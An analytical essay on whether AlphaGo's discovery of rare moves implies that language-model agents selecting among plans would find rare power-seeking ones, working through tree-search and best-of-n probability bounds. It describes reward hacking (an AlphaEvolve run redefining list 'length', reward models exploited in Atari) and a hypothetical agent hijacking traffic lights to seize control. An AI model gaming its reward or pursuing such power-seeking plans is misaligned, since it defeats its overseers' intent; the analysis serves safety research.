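# Whether evidence from Go search carries over to plan search by language-model agents

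## The argument from Go to plans

DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, developed AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. In the second game it made a move, now known as move 37, that top players at first took for a blunder. Google put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

Some writers on AI safety, the field concerned with preventing serious harm from AI systems, see a warning in this for language-model agents. A language model is a program that learns from a huge body of text to produce more text. An agent is such a model with access to tools, a web browser for instance, so that its output has effects. AlphaGo started from an imitation of human players and arrived at moves that almost no player would make. Perhaps an agent that picks among human-like plans would likewise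 arrive at plans that almost no person would make, including plans to seize power. The inference has five steps:

1. AlphaGo's proposals came from a network that imitated human players.
2. Search over those proposals chose moves that people rarely make.
3. Language models also propose human-like plans, from which an agent selects.
4. For ambitious goals, some rare plans that seize power score highest.
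5. So enough selection finds them.

Go provides evidence on whether search finds rare options that score well. Whether those options involve seeking power is a separate question, which Go can't settle because players have no way to seek power in the game.

### The terms, on a drive to the airport

Suppose a family needs to reach the airport, and an app proposes routes that resemble the way local people drive. The app has a *policy*, a rule or network that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. At the first roundabout, the policy gives the ring road 99 percent and a farm lane 1 percent. A route that takes the farm lane and later another 1 percent turn comes up once in 10,000 proposals (0.01 × 0.01), the same figure Google gave for move 37. The *base distribution* is the set of probabilities with which the app proposes routes, before anyone compares them. The *tail*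 is the routes with very low probability.

*Selection* means generating several options and keeping the one or few that score best. In its simplest form, *best-of-n*, a navigation app would generate n complete routes and keep the quickest. *Search* is selection that looks ahead through the consequences of actions, often one step at a time. An app that searches would follow each turn a few junctions ahead, drop the branches that run into traffic, and put its remaining effort into the others.

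To compare routes, the app needs a *simulator*, which predicts what would follow from a turn without anyone taking it. Here the simulator is a map with live traffic. The app also needs a *scorer*, which gives each option a number for comparison, in this case the predicted minutes. A *verifier* is a scorer that checks whether a finished result meets the goal. The clock at the check-in desk can serve as the verifier here, because it shows whether the family made the flight.

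Suppose the app settles on the farm lanes. If they really are quicker than the ring road, this is *tail discovery*, which means finding an option in the tail that is truly better than the usual ones. But the lanes may look quick only because the map still shows a bridge that the county pulled down last year. That would be *reward hacking*, a high score reached in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. A *power-seeking plan* gains resources, control or freedom from correction well beyond what its authors meant to allow. An example would be breaking into the city's traffic control system and holding every light at green. Judged by minutes alone, this might be an excellent plan, and the family would catch their flight. A plan can therefore seek power without any error in the prediction, unlike the reward hack above, which involves a prediction error but no gain in power.

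### How far the premises match the systems

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes AlphaGo's "policy networks", which select moves, and "value networks", which evaluate board positions. Their training combined imitation of human expert games with reinforcement learning from self-play. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which the system comes to favour actions that earned reward.

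Language models have a similar mixed history. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, describes how a model usually learns first from internet data and then from reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach it skills such as mathematics and coding. So "human-like plans" is only roughly true of a current model, because some selection has already taken place before the agent proposes anything. That weakens the third premise as worded but offers little reassurance, since a plan that was rare in human text may no longer be rare in the model after training has rewarded it.

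Some agents then "select" much as AlphaGo did. *MARVEL* (2026) presents a research assistant that uses Monte Carlo tree search, the family of look-ahead methods that includes AlphaGo's, to devote more computation to the sub-questions that look most promising. *DeepSearch* (2025) moves the tree search into training, where it explores solutions in chunks of 256 tokens (fragments of words) to a depth of about 64 chunks. Many language models, however, write out one line of reasoning, trying an approach and backing up if it fails. Reinforcement learning has shaped that reasoning, but no separate program ranks a list of complete plans.

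The fourth premise, about power, comes from a different line of thought. *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a fictionalised conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, imagines a list of all possible plans for curing cancer and holds that most of those likely to work involve acquiring resources. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, similarly places the danger in any plan that pushes the world into a sufficiently hard-to-reach state. Both start from the space of all possible plans, but an agent draws its plans from a base distribution that leans heavily toward what people would do. A kind of plan that is common in the full space may be extremely rare in that distribution, so a claim about most workable plans needs further argument before it applies to the plans an agent will find.

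### Move 37 as the thing people want

AI safety researchers have also used move 37 as an example of success. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) wanted to extend reinforcement learning from games to useful work, where no score exists. They proposed training a *reward model*, a network that learns from a user's feedback how to rate behaviour, and then training an agent using those ratings as its reward. In the introduction, they cite AlphaGo's move as the kind of "creative and brilliant" solution that people hope to get from machine learning, and contrast it with degenerate solutions, such as exploiting a bug in the simulator. They argue that an agent has to understand its user's intentions to tell the two apart.

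They return to move 37 when they discuss reward hacking. They say the problem is hard because a designer has to close the loopholes without also ruling out solutions like that move. A ban on everything unusual would remove both. Eight years later, Dharna and colleagues make the same point with many more cases, attributing the breakthroughs and the exploits to the same optimisation process.

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) also take AlphaGo as evidence that reinforcement learning goes beyond the strategies that experts understand. They explain that Move 37 was good because the reward in Go is exactly right. Where the reward may be wrong, a baffling strategy is either a good idea that people had never discovered or a bad one that the reward misjudged because it was so unfamiliar. They add that people cannot be relied on to notice that they must decide between these two possibilities,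 let alone to decide correctly.

### Four differences between a Go board and the world

Go differs from real-world planning in at least four ways, and each can keep an agent from finding rare plans or lead it to bad ones.

The rules of Go are a perfect simulator because they determine exactly what position follows each move, with no chance or hidden information. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, the roboticist Eric Jang points out that a powerful enough computer could work through every possible future and always stay among the winning ones. He later contrasts mathematics, where a reasoner can back up and see which paths look good, with a business negotiation, which is "less of a tree". An agent planning a negotiation can only guess how the other side will respond. It may reject an unusual offer that would have worked because its guess is too pessimistic, or choose a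 plan that fails because its guess is too optimistic. Comparing more plans makes the second problem worse, because each extra candidate is another chance for an overrated plan to rank first.

Winning at Go is also an unambiguous reward. Human players end a game by agreeing on whose stones are dead, but Go programs use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which let a computer count every point without judgement. Leike and colleagues observe that real tasks have no such count, and that the objective is available only indirectly, through what the user intends. A reward model is reliable mainly on cases like those it learned from, so it may give a brilliant but strange plan a low score, or a useless one a high score. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment on Atari games in which an agent trained against a fixed reward model kept scoring higher on the model while its actual game score collapsed.

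Search can miss a good, rare option even with a perfect simulator and a clear reward. In the fourth game, Lee Sedol played move 78, to which Google gave the same odds of 1 in 10,000, and went on to win. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says AlphaGo failed to recognise the move because it was far from the positions the system had met before. The rules determined who had won a finished game, but during a game AlphaGo had to estimate who would win.

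A program can check a finished game of Go almost instantly, so it can learn from enormous numbers of them. Plans take much more work to check. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes fantasy novels, where somebody has to read the whole book to score it. If a person needs ten hours to judge each plan, and one in 10,000 is good, finding a good one takes 100,000 hours on average, or more than eleven years of nonstop reading. Trying plans out for real is worse, because the world, unlike a simulation, can't be restarted after a disaster. These difficulties limit how many plans anyone can select from, and so keep much of the tail out of reach. But they also push developers toward quick automatic scores, which have loopholes. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied people using AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models repeatedly modify programs and an automatic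 evaluator scores the results. The study found frequent reward hacking. One user reported that the system had invented a new type of list and changed what "length" meant for it.

Finally, AlphaGo could make only legal moves. Even its most improbable move placed a stone on one of the board's 361 points and could not interfere with the referee or the clock. A reader commenting under *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* argues that chess programs behave as intended because programmers can describe the whole search space and confine the program to it. The same reader warns that a general agent told to become the best at chess might acquire resources instead. An agent with a web browser can send messages, spend money and run code, so its options may include harmful actions that the task's rules don't exclude. Some video games have similar gaps. Leike and colleagues mention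 that *Super Mario World* lets a player execute arbitrary code from inside the game, which in theory would allow an agent to write itself a higher score.

The same openness makes the search much harder. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists tree search in the style of AlphaGo among the unsuccessful attempts in developing that language model. It attributes the failure to the space of possible texts, which is exponentially larger than that of chess, and to the difficulty of training a value model that can judge half-finished answers. Jang adds a third obstacle. AlphaGo's search chooses where to look next partly by counting how often it has already tried each move, but a language model will hardly ever produce the same thought twice, so the counts are of little use. He does not rule out that language models will use lookahead again, though perhaps not in the same form as AlphaGo.

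## AlphaGo and move 37

A game of Go lasts about 150 moves, with about 250 legal choices at each. No computer can check all 250^150 continuations, a number with 360 digits. AlphaGo therefore needed a way to consider only a few moves at each turn, and a way to judge a position without playing on to the end. Silver and his co-authors built the move selector from human games and the position evaluator mainly from games the program played against itself. This split explains how a program whose suggestions imitated people could play move 37.

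### Proposals from people, judgements from self-play

The network that proposed moves learned from 160,000 games by strong amateurs on the KGS Go Server, a site for online play. Training raised the probability that the network gave to the human's move in each of the games' 29.4 million positions. On positions held back from training, a slow version that averaged its outputs over eight rotations and reflections of the board chose the human move 57.0 percent of the time. The best earlier result from another group was 44.4 percent. The version that played matches was more than ten times faster and chose the human move 55.4 percent of the time.

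The team then improved a copy of this policy network through self-play. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and after each game the training made its moves more likely if it had won and less likely if it had lost. After a day of training on 50 graphics processors, the copy won more than 80 percent of its games against the original. It also won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program of the time, although Pachi ran 100,000 simulations per move and the copy did not look ahead.

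The stronger policy then played 30 million games against itself, and a value network learned from these games to predict the winner from a single position. Its output runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so 0 means an even game and 0.1 means a 55 percent chance of winning.

AlphaGo's second way of judging positions was the *rollout*, in which a much cruder policy played the game to the end for both sides and the rules determined the winner. This policy also learned from human games. It matched the human move only 24.2 percent of the time, but it picked a move in two millionths of a second. A single rollout was not very informative because both sides played badly, but the average of many was.

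The search ties these parts together in a tree of positions, which it grows through thousands of simulations:

1. Starting from the position on the board, follow the moves with the best selection score (explained below) until the line leaves the tree.
2. Rate the position reached there, giving half the weight to the value network and half to a rollout.
3. Add this rating to the running average of every move along the way.
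4. Once a move has more than 40 visits, add the position after it to the tree, along with the policy network's probabilities for the next moves.

When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average result, because a few outliers can distort an average.

Silver and his co-authors measured each part's contribution by removing parts and holding a tournament. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a 230-point lead means winning about 79 percent of games.

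| What proposed the moves | What scored the positions | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Policy network | Value network and rollouts | 2890 |
| Policy network | Rollouts only | 2416 |
| Policy network | Value network only | 2177 |
| Cruder policy based on patterns | Value network and rollouts | 2077 |
| Policy network | Nothing (no search) | 1517 |

The first and last rows have the same human-like proposals. Playing the most likely human move gave a rating of 1517, while searching over those proposals gave 2890, close to the 2908 of Fan Hui, the European champion. A larger version running on many machines beat Fan Hui five games to nil in October 2015. The proposals mattered too, since a cruder policy lowered the full program's rating by about 800 points, but imitating human moves did not limit how well the program could play.

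AlphaGo played better when its search used move proposals from the network trained to imitate humans than when it used proposals from the self-play policy, even though the self-play policy was a much stronger player. Silver et al. think this is "presumably because humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas self-play training concentrates on the single best one. They report no experiment that isolates the cause, but the explanation fits how the search works. The search can discard a bad suggestion after a few simulations, but it may take a very long time to try a good move that the network gave almost no probability. For judging positions, however, a value network trained on the self-play policy's games did better than one trained on the imitator's games.

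### How a rare move gets its first look

At every position in the tree, the search follows the move with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(total visits) / (1 + visits to a)

Here s is the position and a is a move. Q is the average rating of the simulations that have gone through the move. P is the probability the policy network gives the move, which researchers call the *prior* because it comes before any search. The constant c (5 in the published version) sets how strongly the search favours moves it has hardly tried. "Total visits" is the number of simulations that have passed through the position.

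The second term is a bonus for moves the search has rarely tried. It starts in proportion to the prior, grows slowly as simulations go to other moves, and shrinks each time the search tries the move. An untried move has no average, so its Q starts at zero, the value of an even game. The 2016 paper gives new moves zero visits and zero totals. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, explicitly sets Q to zero for new moves in AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned without human games.

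Suppose the current favourite has an average of 0.1, a 55 percent chance of winning, and a rare move has a prior of 0.0001. The rare move starts at zero, so its bonus has to make up a gap of 0.1. With no visits to the rare move, the denominator is 1, and the sum is:

5 × 0.0001 × √(total visits) = 0.1
√(total visits) = 200
total visits = 40,000

So the search first tries the move after roughly 40,000 simulations. The exact number is slightly higher because the favourite also has a small bonus. Rollouts ran at about 1,000 per second on each processor thread, so a machine with 48 processors, running one thread on each, would complete 40,000 in about a second.

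The wait is inversely proportional to the square of the prior. It would be 4 simulations for a prior of 1 in 100, 400 for 1 in 1,000, and 400 million for one in a million. The figure of 40,000 for a prior of 1 in 10,000 therefore illustrates the rule rather than reconstructing what happened in Seoul. The value of c comes from the match against Fan Hui, and the version that beat Lee Sedol may have used another. AlphaGo also adjusted the network's raw probabilities with a softmax temperature of 0.67. On the usual definition, a temperature below 1 makes unlikely moves even less likely, and this one could reduce a probability of 1 in 10,000 to a few in a million. The wait would then be tens or hundreds of millions of simulations.

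But the gap may be smaller than 0.1, or there may be no gap. If the program seems to be losing and the favourite's average drops below zero as a result, an untried move, however low its prior, soon looks better than the favourite.

The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) discusses whether AlphaGo evaluates every legal move at least once. The formula doesn't guarantee this for a fixed thinking time. But an untried move's bonus keeps growing while the search simulates other moves, so the search would eventually try every legal move. In Go this takes little compute, because trying 300 unlikely moves once each would use less than 1 percent of 40,000 simulations.

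### Why the move then needs a good rating

After the first visit, a real rating replaces the default of zero, and the bonus halves because its denominator goes from 1 to 2.

If the rating is −0.1, the bonus, now halved, has to cover a gap of 0.2. The search makes the second visit only after 640,000 simulations in total and the third after 1.44 million, so in practice it has dropped the move.

If the rating is 0.2, the move beats the favourite's 0.1 without any bonus, and the search keeps simulating it for as long as its average stays high enough. After about forty visits, the search adds the resulting position to the tree and starts comparing the opponent's replies. One strong reply can lower the average enough to rule the move out. If the search finds none, the move needs about 40,000 visits to overtake the favourite and become AlphaGo's choice. The match version of AlphaGo helped moves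 that gained visits late by continuing to search when the most-visited move did not have the highest average.

If the rare move's rating is 0.1, the same as the favourite's, the bonuses divide the visits roughly in proportion to the priors. A favourite with a prior of 0.5 would receive 5,000 visits for each visit to the rare move. So the program chooses the human-like move when the ratings are equal, and a rare move has to look better than the usual choice before the program will play it. In this example, a lead of about one percentage point in the chance of winning would be enough.

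### What "1 in 10,000" measured

Move 37 resembled a familiar shape, the shoulder hit, but was farther from the edge of the board than usual. Redmond, the professional commentating on the live broadcast, put the stone on his display board and then moved it, apparently thinking its position was an input error. Lee Sedol spent about 15 minutes on his reply.

The figure of 1 in 10,000 seems to date from the week of the match, when the journalist Cade Metz reported it for *Wired*, citing David Silver. A copy of Metz's report, *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016), opens with a machine that "knew" its move would make no sense to the people in the room. What it "knew" was the prior, the probability its policy network gave the move. The network was trained to predict human moves, so this probability is an estimate of how often a strong player would choose the move in that position. After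 the match, Google accordingly described the figure as the chance of the move "being played by a human". Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page now leaves out the human and gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance "of being used", which sounds like the different claim that AlphaGo itself had been unlikely to play it.

The one-in-10,000 figure is a network's extrapolation from other positions, not a count from actual games. Such a count would hardly be possible, because a full-board position 36 moves into a game almost never recurs. The published network was trained on games by strong amateurs rather than by professionals at Lee Sedol's level.

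With 36 stones on the board, about 325 points are free. A player choosing among them at random would have a 1 in 325 chance of playing move 37, and the network's estimate of the chance that a human would play it was about 30 times lower. But a few sensible moves take up most of the probability in any Go position, so a great many legal moves must have very low probabilities. Most of those moves are bad. Move 37 was unusual because it had such a low prior and turned out to be good.

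### How later programs rate the move

The quality of move 37 is less certain than its reputation suggests. The most informed account comes from the main developer of KataGo, a strong Go program, in a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, *what was so great about move 37*. According to the developer, modern programs' evaluation of the position barely changes over move 37 and the next two or three moves, Lee Sedol's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about equally good. Another participant writes that stronger engines rate the move as very good but not optimal.

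DeepMind has told it differently. Its AlphaGo page calls the move "pivotal" and credits it with upending centuries of traditional wisdom, and Google DeepMind (2026) still describes it as a glimpse of what AI might do creatively. The developer's comment is not a published analysis. But anyone can run KataGo on the position, and a company's page about its own triumph is the weaker authority on how much one move was worth. (Lee Sedol did say that the move convinced him AlphaGo was creative. A move can be original without being decisive.)

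If the developer is right, move 37 is a doubtful case of tail discovery. The selection rule favours the familiar move in a tie, so AlphaGo must have rated move 37 above the alternatives, unless the move's prior was much higher than Silver reported. Either AlphaGo detected a small but real advantage, or it slightly overestimated the move and the error happened to do no harm. A difference of one percentage point in the estimate would have decided the choice, and the value network could easily be off by that much.

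The games of AlphaGo Master, a later version that also began by imitating human players, are stronger evidence of tail discovery than move 37, because one startling move proves little about whether unusual play is better. In January 2017 it beat top professionals 60 games to nil online. KataGo's developer says that, according to modern programs' evaluations, the human was already doing very badly by the end of the opening in many of those games. An early lead in so many games is hard to put down to luck. Professionals have since changed which opening patterns they play.

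The developer also says that a recent KataGo network gives move 37 a probability of about 25 percent before any search, roughly 2,500 times the 2016 figure. KataGo's network learned from an enormous number of self-play games instead of from people. Retraining a policy on the results of search can therefore make a rare move obvious.

The developer also doubts that finding the move took deep search. The move involved no critical tactics, and the positions that could follow were fairly plain, so the difficulty lay in judging whether they would turn out well over the next 50 to 100 moves. This account fits KataGo, whose policy suggests the move at once. AlphaGo's policy gave it a prior of only 1 in 10,000, so the search had to bring the move up and the value estimate had to keep it under consideration. But once the search had reached the move, AlphaGo could rely mostly on a good general judgement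 of the position to evaluate it.

### Move 78

Lee Sedol's move 78 was as improbable as move 37, but AlphaGo, which had found the one, handled the other badly enough to lose.

AlphaGo used the same formula to search its own moves and the opponent's replies, which gave it two ways to miss a strong reply. First, a reply with a tiny prior may go untried until its position in the tree has received thousands of simulations, and a position several moves ahead receives only a fraction of the total. Second, even after the search tries the reply, the value network may wrongly rate the resulting position as still good for AlphaGo. The search then goes back to the replies with higher priors, much as it did with the move rated −0.1 in the example above.

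It is hard to tell from the formula whether AlphaGo's search was slow to try move 78 or tried it and misjudged it. If AlphaGo already rated itself well ahead, though, delay is the less likely explanation. All the familiar replies would then have negative averages from the opponent's side, so an untried reply, with its default value of zero, would look attractive. That leaves misjudgement, which fits the explanation that the move took AlphaGo far from the positions it had met before.

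According to KataGo's developer, even programs much stronger than AlphaGo are superb at positions with many reasonable moves and gradual trade-offs but weakest in sharp tactical fights, where a single exact sequence decides the outcome and professionals still sometimes calculate better than the top programs. So two equally rare moves can differ greatly in how hard they are to find. If a general impression of the resulting position is enough to show that a move is good, one visit may suffice. If the move's merit only appears after a long, precise sequence, the search must also find the right continuation, and many of those later moves may have low priors too.

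### How often strong play stays ordinary

Move 37 is famous because it was an exception, and AlphaGo Zero's results suggest how large an exception it was. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only from games against itself. After three days, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

AlphaGo Zero had no human games to imitate, so it might have developed a style of Go completely unlike human play. Silver and colleagues tested its network, without search, on positions from professional games and counted how often its top choice matched the professional's move. For comparison, they trained a network of the same design to predict human moves.

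| Network | Agreement with professional moves |
|---|---|
| Human games, 20 blocks | 54.3% |
| Self-play for 3 days, 20 blocks | 49.0% |
| Self-play for 40 days, 40 blocks | 51.3% |

"Blocks" are groups of layers, so the last network was the largest. The larger self-play network was trained without human games, but its first choice matched the professional's move about half the time. This came within three percentage points of the rate for the network trained on human games.

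Some of the moves that differed from the professional's were ordinary. Even the network trained to predict human moves disagreed with the professional in 45.7 percent of positions, since good players often have several reasonable options. The percentages don't measure how unusual the disagreements were, because a second choice that any professional might have made counts the same as a move like move 37. They also leave out the search, which could make the final choice more or less likely to match the professional's.

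The program's training shows a similar pattern. After three hours it played greedily for captures, like a human beginner. Later it rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use. At one stage it most often played a corner invasion common in professional play, and then it switched to a variation that people had not known. Silver and colleagues suspect that its strategy was "qualitatively different to human play", because it beat the human-trained program while predicting human moves less well. Its strategy could differ in this way and still share much with human play, because strong play overlaps heavily with ordinary play, and a modest number of departures can matter a great deal when each one is a real improvement.

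### Where the value estimate came from

The search keeps a rare move only if it rates the move well, so the success of AlphaGo's departures from human play depended on ratings that were reliable in positions people seldom reach. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that the good rating for move 37 must have come from the value network, and hence from self-play, because the policy network and the rollout policy had both learned from human games. This slightly overstates the case against the rollouts. A rollout begins after the rare move has been played, so even a policy that would never have chosen the move can play on from there and win. Half of AlphaGo's rating came from rollouts, and they may well have helped. But their play was crude, and crude play tends to waste a move whose benefits emerge over 50 or 100 moves.

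The value network's training fits the argument better. Silver and his colleagues first trained it on the human games. It memorised how those games had ended instead of learning to judge positions, and its error was about twice as high on new games (0.37) as on the training games (0.19). With self-play data, the two errors were nearly equal, at 0.234 on new games and 0.226 on the training games.

The value network's training data came from 30 million games. In each game, the human-like policy played the opening moves up to a randomly chosen point. The program then made one move at random from all the legal ones, the stronger self-play policy finished the game, and the rules determined the winner. To make the data more varied, the team kept only one position from each game, the one right after the random move, together with the final result. Every training example therefore followed a move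 that nobody had selected for being good or for being human.

In the version that played Lee Sedol, according to Silver and colleagues, the value network learned from fast games played by the full AlphaGo program, including its search, and the team repeated this procedure several times. Which positions the training covered still depended partly on luck. According to the blog post, a second AlphaGo trained in the same way might never have come across positions like the one after move 37, and then it would not have learned to value them.

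The case shows that a human-like prior does not confine a search to human-like moves when the value estimate is also good for other moves. A low prior delays a move's consideration and makes it lose ties, but a clearly higher value estimate overcomes both. AlphaGo's value estimates came from self-play under exact rules, which supplied the next position and the true winner for as many unusual games as the team chose to run. The same search missed a winning move where those estimates did not extend, as apparently happened with move 78.

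## How many samples it takes to reach a rare plan

AlphaGo's selection rule eventually led it to try even neglected moves, but best-of-n has no such rule. An agent using best-of-n can choose only among the plans its language model happens to write, so the model has to produce a rare plan by chance before that plan's score can affect the choice. The number of samples this takes depends on whether the agent draws whole plans or selects at every step, and on whether its developers retrain the model on what the agent selected.

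### The limit on best-of-n

Suppose a language model proposes a certain plan with probability p. Any exact wording of a plan, even a dull one, is extremely improbable, so p here means the combined probability of all the wordings that amount to the same plan. One draw misses the plan with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of drawing it at least once is therefore

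1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model has probability p of writing a given plan in one draft, the chance that the plan appears among n drafts is at most the sum of the n individual chances, n × p. Best-of-n can only select a plan that appears among its drafts, so it makes a plan at most n times as likely as a single draft would, however good or bad the scorer is. The same limit holds for a whole category, such as all plans that seize power. If a model writes power-seeking plans once in a billion drafts, best-of-100 will select one at most once in 10 million decisions, on average.

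Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability that best-of-n selects each option when no two options have the same score. Let F be the chance that a single draw scores no higher than the option, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. The option wins with probability F^n − (F⁻)^n, because no draw can score higher and at least one must be the option itself. For the top-scoring option, F is 1 and F⁻ is 1 − p, which gives the formula above. Best-of-10 makes a rare option from the middle of the ranking about 50 times less likely than a single draw does, and a rare option becomes more likely only if it outscores more than about 77 percent of draws.

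Researchers usually measure how far selection has moved a policy from its base distribution by the *KL divergence*. For each option, take the logarithm of how many times likelier selection has made it, then average over the options in proportion to how often the new policy chooses them. For best-of-n, the divergence is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. For a million samples this comes to 13.82 − 1.00 = 12.82. Dividing by log 2, which is 0.693, converts it into about 18.5 bits, where one bit stands for a doubling of probability.

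| Draws | Limit on divergence | Chance of drawing a 1-in-10,000 plan | Chance of drawing a 1-in-a-billion plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 bits | 0.1% | 1 in 100 million |
| 100 | 5.2 bits | 1% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 8.5 bits | 9.5% | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 11.8 bits | 63% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 18.5 bits | almost certain | 1 in 1,000 |

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. Earlier papers had treated it as exact. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Once best-of-n nearly always returns the better one, that output is about twice as likely as before. The divergence is then close to one bit, and more draws cannot raise it above that.

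Another of their examples shows why average divergence is a poor warning of rare events. A model has five possible outputs. The best has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. As n grows, the divergence levels off at about 2 bits until n approaches 10,000, then climbs toward 13 bits. Yet at n = 100 the policy returns the rare output in 1 percent of cases, a hundred times as often as the base model, and this adds less than a tenth of a bit to the divergence. If the rare output were a catastrophe, the n-fold limit would be more useful than the average divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also bounds a family of divergences that can give more weight to the largest increases in probability. At the extreme of that family, its formula becomes log n, which is the n-fold limit expressed as a logarithm.

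The limit assumes somebody fixes n in advance. Beirami and colleagues also analyse a method that keeps drawing until a draft reaches a required score. If a fraction w of drafts passes, the method takes 1/w draws on average and makes every passing draft 1/w times as likely. A developer who sets the required score without knowing w therefore has no known limit on that increase. Suppose one draft in a billion is a power-seeking plan, and only those drafts reach the required score. The method will then always end with a power-seeking plan, after a billion draws on average.

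The limit also applies to only one decision at a time. If 100 million users each receive the best of ten drafts, the model has written a billion drafts, and on average one of them contains the one-in-a-billion plan. For real models, it is hard to know how many samples it takes to reach a rare output. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) develops a way to estimate, for each prompt, how many samples a model will probably produce before an unsafe one.

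### Selecting at every step

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and the model proposes the right next step with probability 1/10 whenever the steps so far are right. The model proposes the whole plan with probability (1/10)^20, so an agent that draws complete plans needs about 10^20 samples to find it. At a million plans a second, that would take about three million years.

An agent can instead draw 50 candidates for the first step, keep the best, draw 50 candidates for the second step, and so on. Suppose its scorer always ranks the right step first when it is among the candidates. Then

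chance that the right step is among 50 candidates: 1 − 0.9^50 = 0.995
chance that this happens at all 20 steps: 0.90
total draws: 20 × 50 = 1,000

So about 1,000 draws find the plan 90 percent of the time. At each step, n draws can still raise a probability at most n-fold, so 50 draws could raise it 50-fold, and a tenfold rise is enough. The rises multiply across steps, so twenty tenfold rises give the full factor of 10^20.

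The calculation assumes that the scorer can identify the right step before the plan's outcome is known. If it can check only finished plans, the agent again needs 10^20 draws. Errors also compound across steps, so if the scorer picks the right step 90 percent of the time, the chance of finding the plan falls from 90 percent to about 11 percent. If it picks the right step half the time, the chance is about one in a million. At any step where the scores don't distinguish the candidates, the agent picks one at random, and its chance falls by a factor of ten.

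A rare plan is even harder to reach when one of its steps looks like a mistake. Suppose the plan needs a sacrifice at step 10, and the scorer ranks the sacrifice below every alternative. The agent will keep the sacrifice only if all 50 candidates are the sacrifice, which has a probability of 10^−50. With a single draw and no scorer, the chance at that step would be 1 in 10. A misleading scorer can therefore prevent the agent from finding a plan that the model alone would occasionally produce.

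Language models can use a version of this method that selects an answer block by block. Beirami and colleagues write that it generally needs about a tenth as many samples as ordinary best-of-n for a similar balance of reward and divergence. This reduction is much smaller than the one in the 20-step example. A likely reason is that half-finished text is hard to score, which is also why DeepSeek-R1's tree search failed.

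Stepwise selection can therefore reach only plans whose early steps already score well. It can reach a plan to seize power if, for instance, getting an administrator's password scores well even though the task doesn't call for it. A scorer that accurately predicts final results might rate that step highly, but one that compares each step with how people usually do the task probably would not.

### Retraining on what the search selected

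Neither kind of selection changes the model, so the next search starts from the same base distribution. Developers can also train the model on the selected outputs, which makes it more likely to propose similar ones. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta fine-tuned its language model Llama 2 on the results of best-of-n.

The gains from repeated retraining compound. If a model learned to reproduce best-of-10 exactly, then best-of-10 on the new model would match best-of-100 on the original. Six rounds would match best-of-a-million, since each round raises F to the tenth power. Retraining doesn't reduce the number of samples needed to find a rare plan the first time, because the plan still has to appear in the training data. But once the model has learned the plan, every later user gets it without the search.

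Real networks also generalise from their training data, so retraining can exceed even the n-fold limit. Suppose the scorer for the 20-step plan evaluates only finished drafts but counts how many steps are right. An average draft has two right steps, and the best of ten has about four. After retraining on these winners, the network would propose each right step with a probability of about 1/5 instead of 1/10. The whole plan would then be about 2^20, or a million, times as likely, even if the training data contained no complete example. After seven or eight rounds, the network would propose the plan almost every time. This is an idealised case, in which the network learns each step separately and the scorer gives credit for partial success. Without partial credit, the network would learn nothing about the plan from the winners.

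The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes retraining central to his account of AlphaGo Zero, *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, first posted in 2017. AlphaGo Zero picks each move with 1,600 steps of tree search, and its policy network learns to predict the search's choice so that it can suggest good moves directly. Better suggestions make the search stronger, which gives the network a better target to learn. After enough rounds, a plan's rarity in human behaviour is a poor guide to how often the model will propose it, as with KataGo and move 37.

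Christiano hoped to use the same loop to make AI systems safer. His proposal, *capability amplification*, replaces AlphaGo Zero's network with a weak policy and the tree search with many calls to that policy, for example to break a question into parts and answer each one. The policy then learns to give the amplified answer directly, and the process repeats. Amplification must preserve the policy's good intentions while improving it, whereas reinforcement learning needs a reward that tracks what people care about. Christiano says tree search toward a simple goal in the real world would not preserve those intentions, but letting a well-meaning policy "think longer" might.

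Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected that the comparison leaves out the exact test of who wins at the end of AlphaGo's tree search. In his view, that test keeps the system aimed at winning. He imagined a network that plays somewhat better Go the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 rounds, runs it for another 200 rounds, and repeats the procedure. If the original network's play stops improving after a while, the copies have no external check on whether they are getting better or worse, so they can only converge on the evaluation the original would have reached.

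Christiano accepted that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he didn't consider this a strong objection because he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually. A commenter on his post argues, much as Yudkowsky does, that somebody wins a simulated game of Go even if both sides play at random, so the training always receives a true signal. Someone replied, agreeing that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" than amplification in general.

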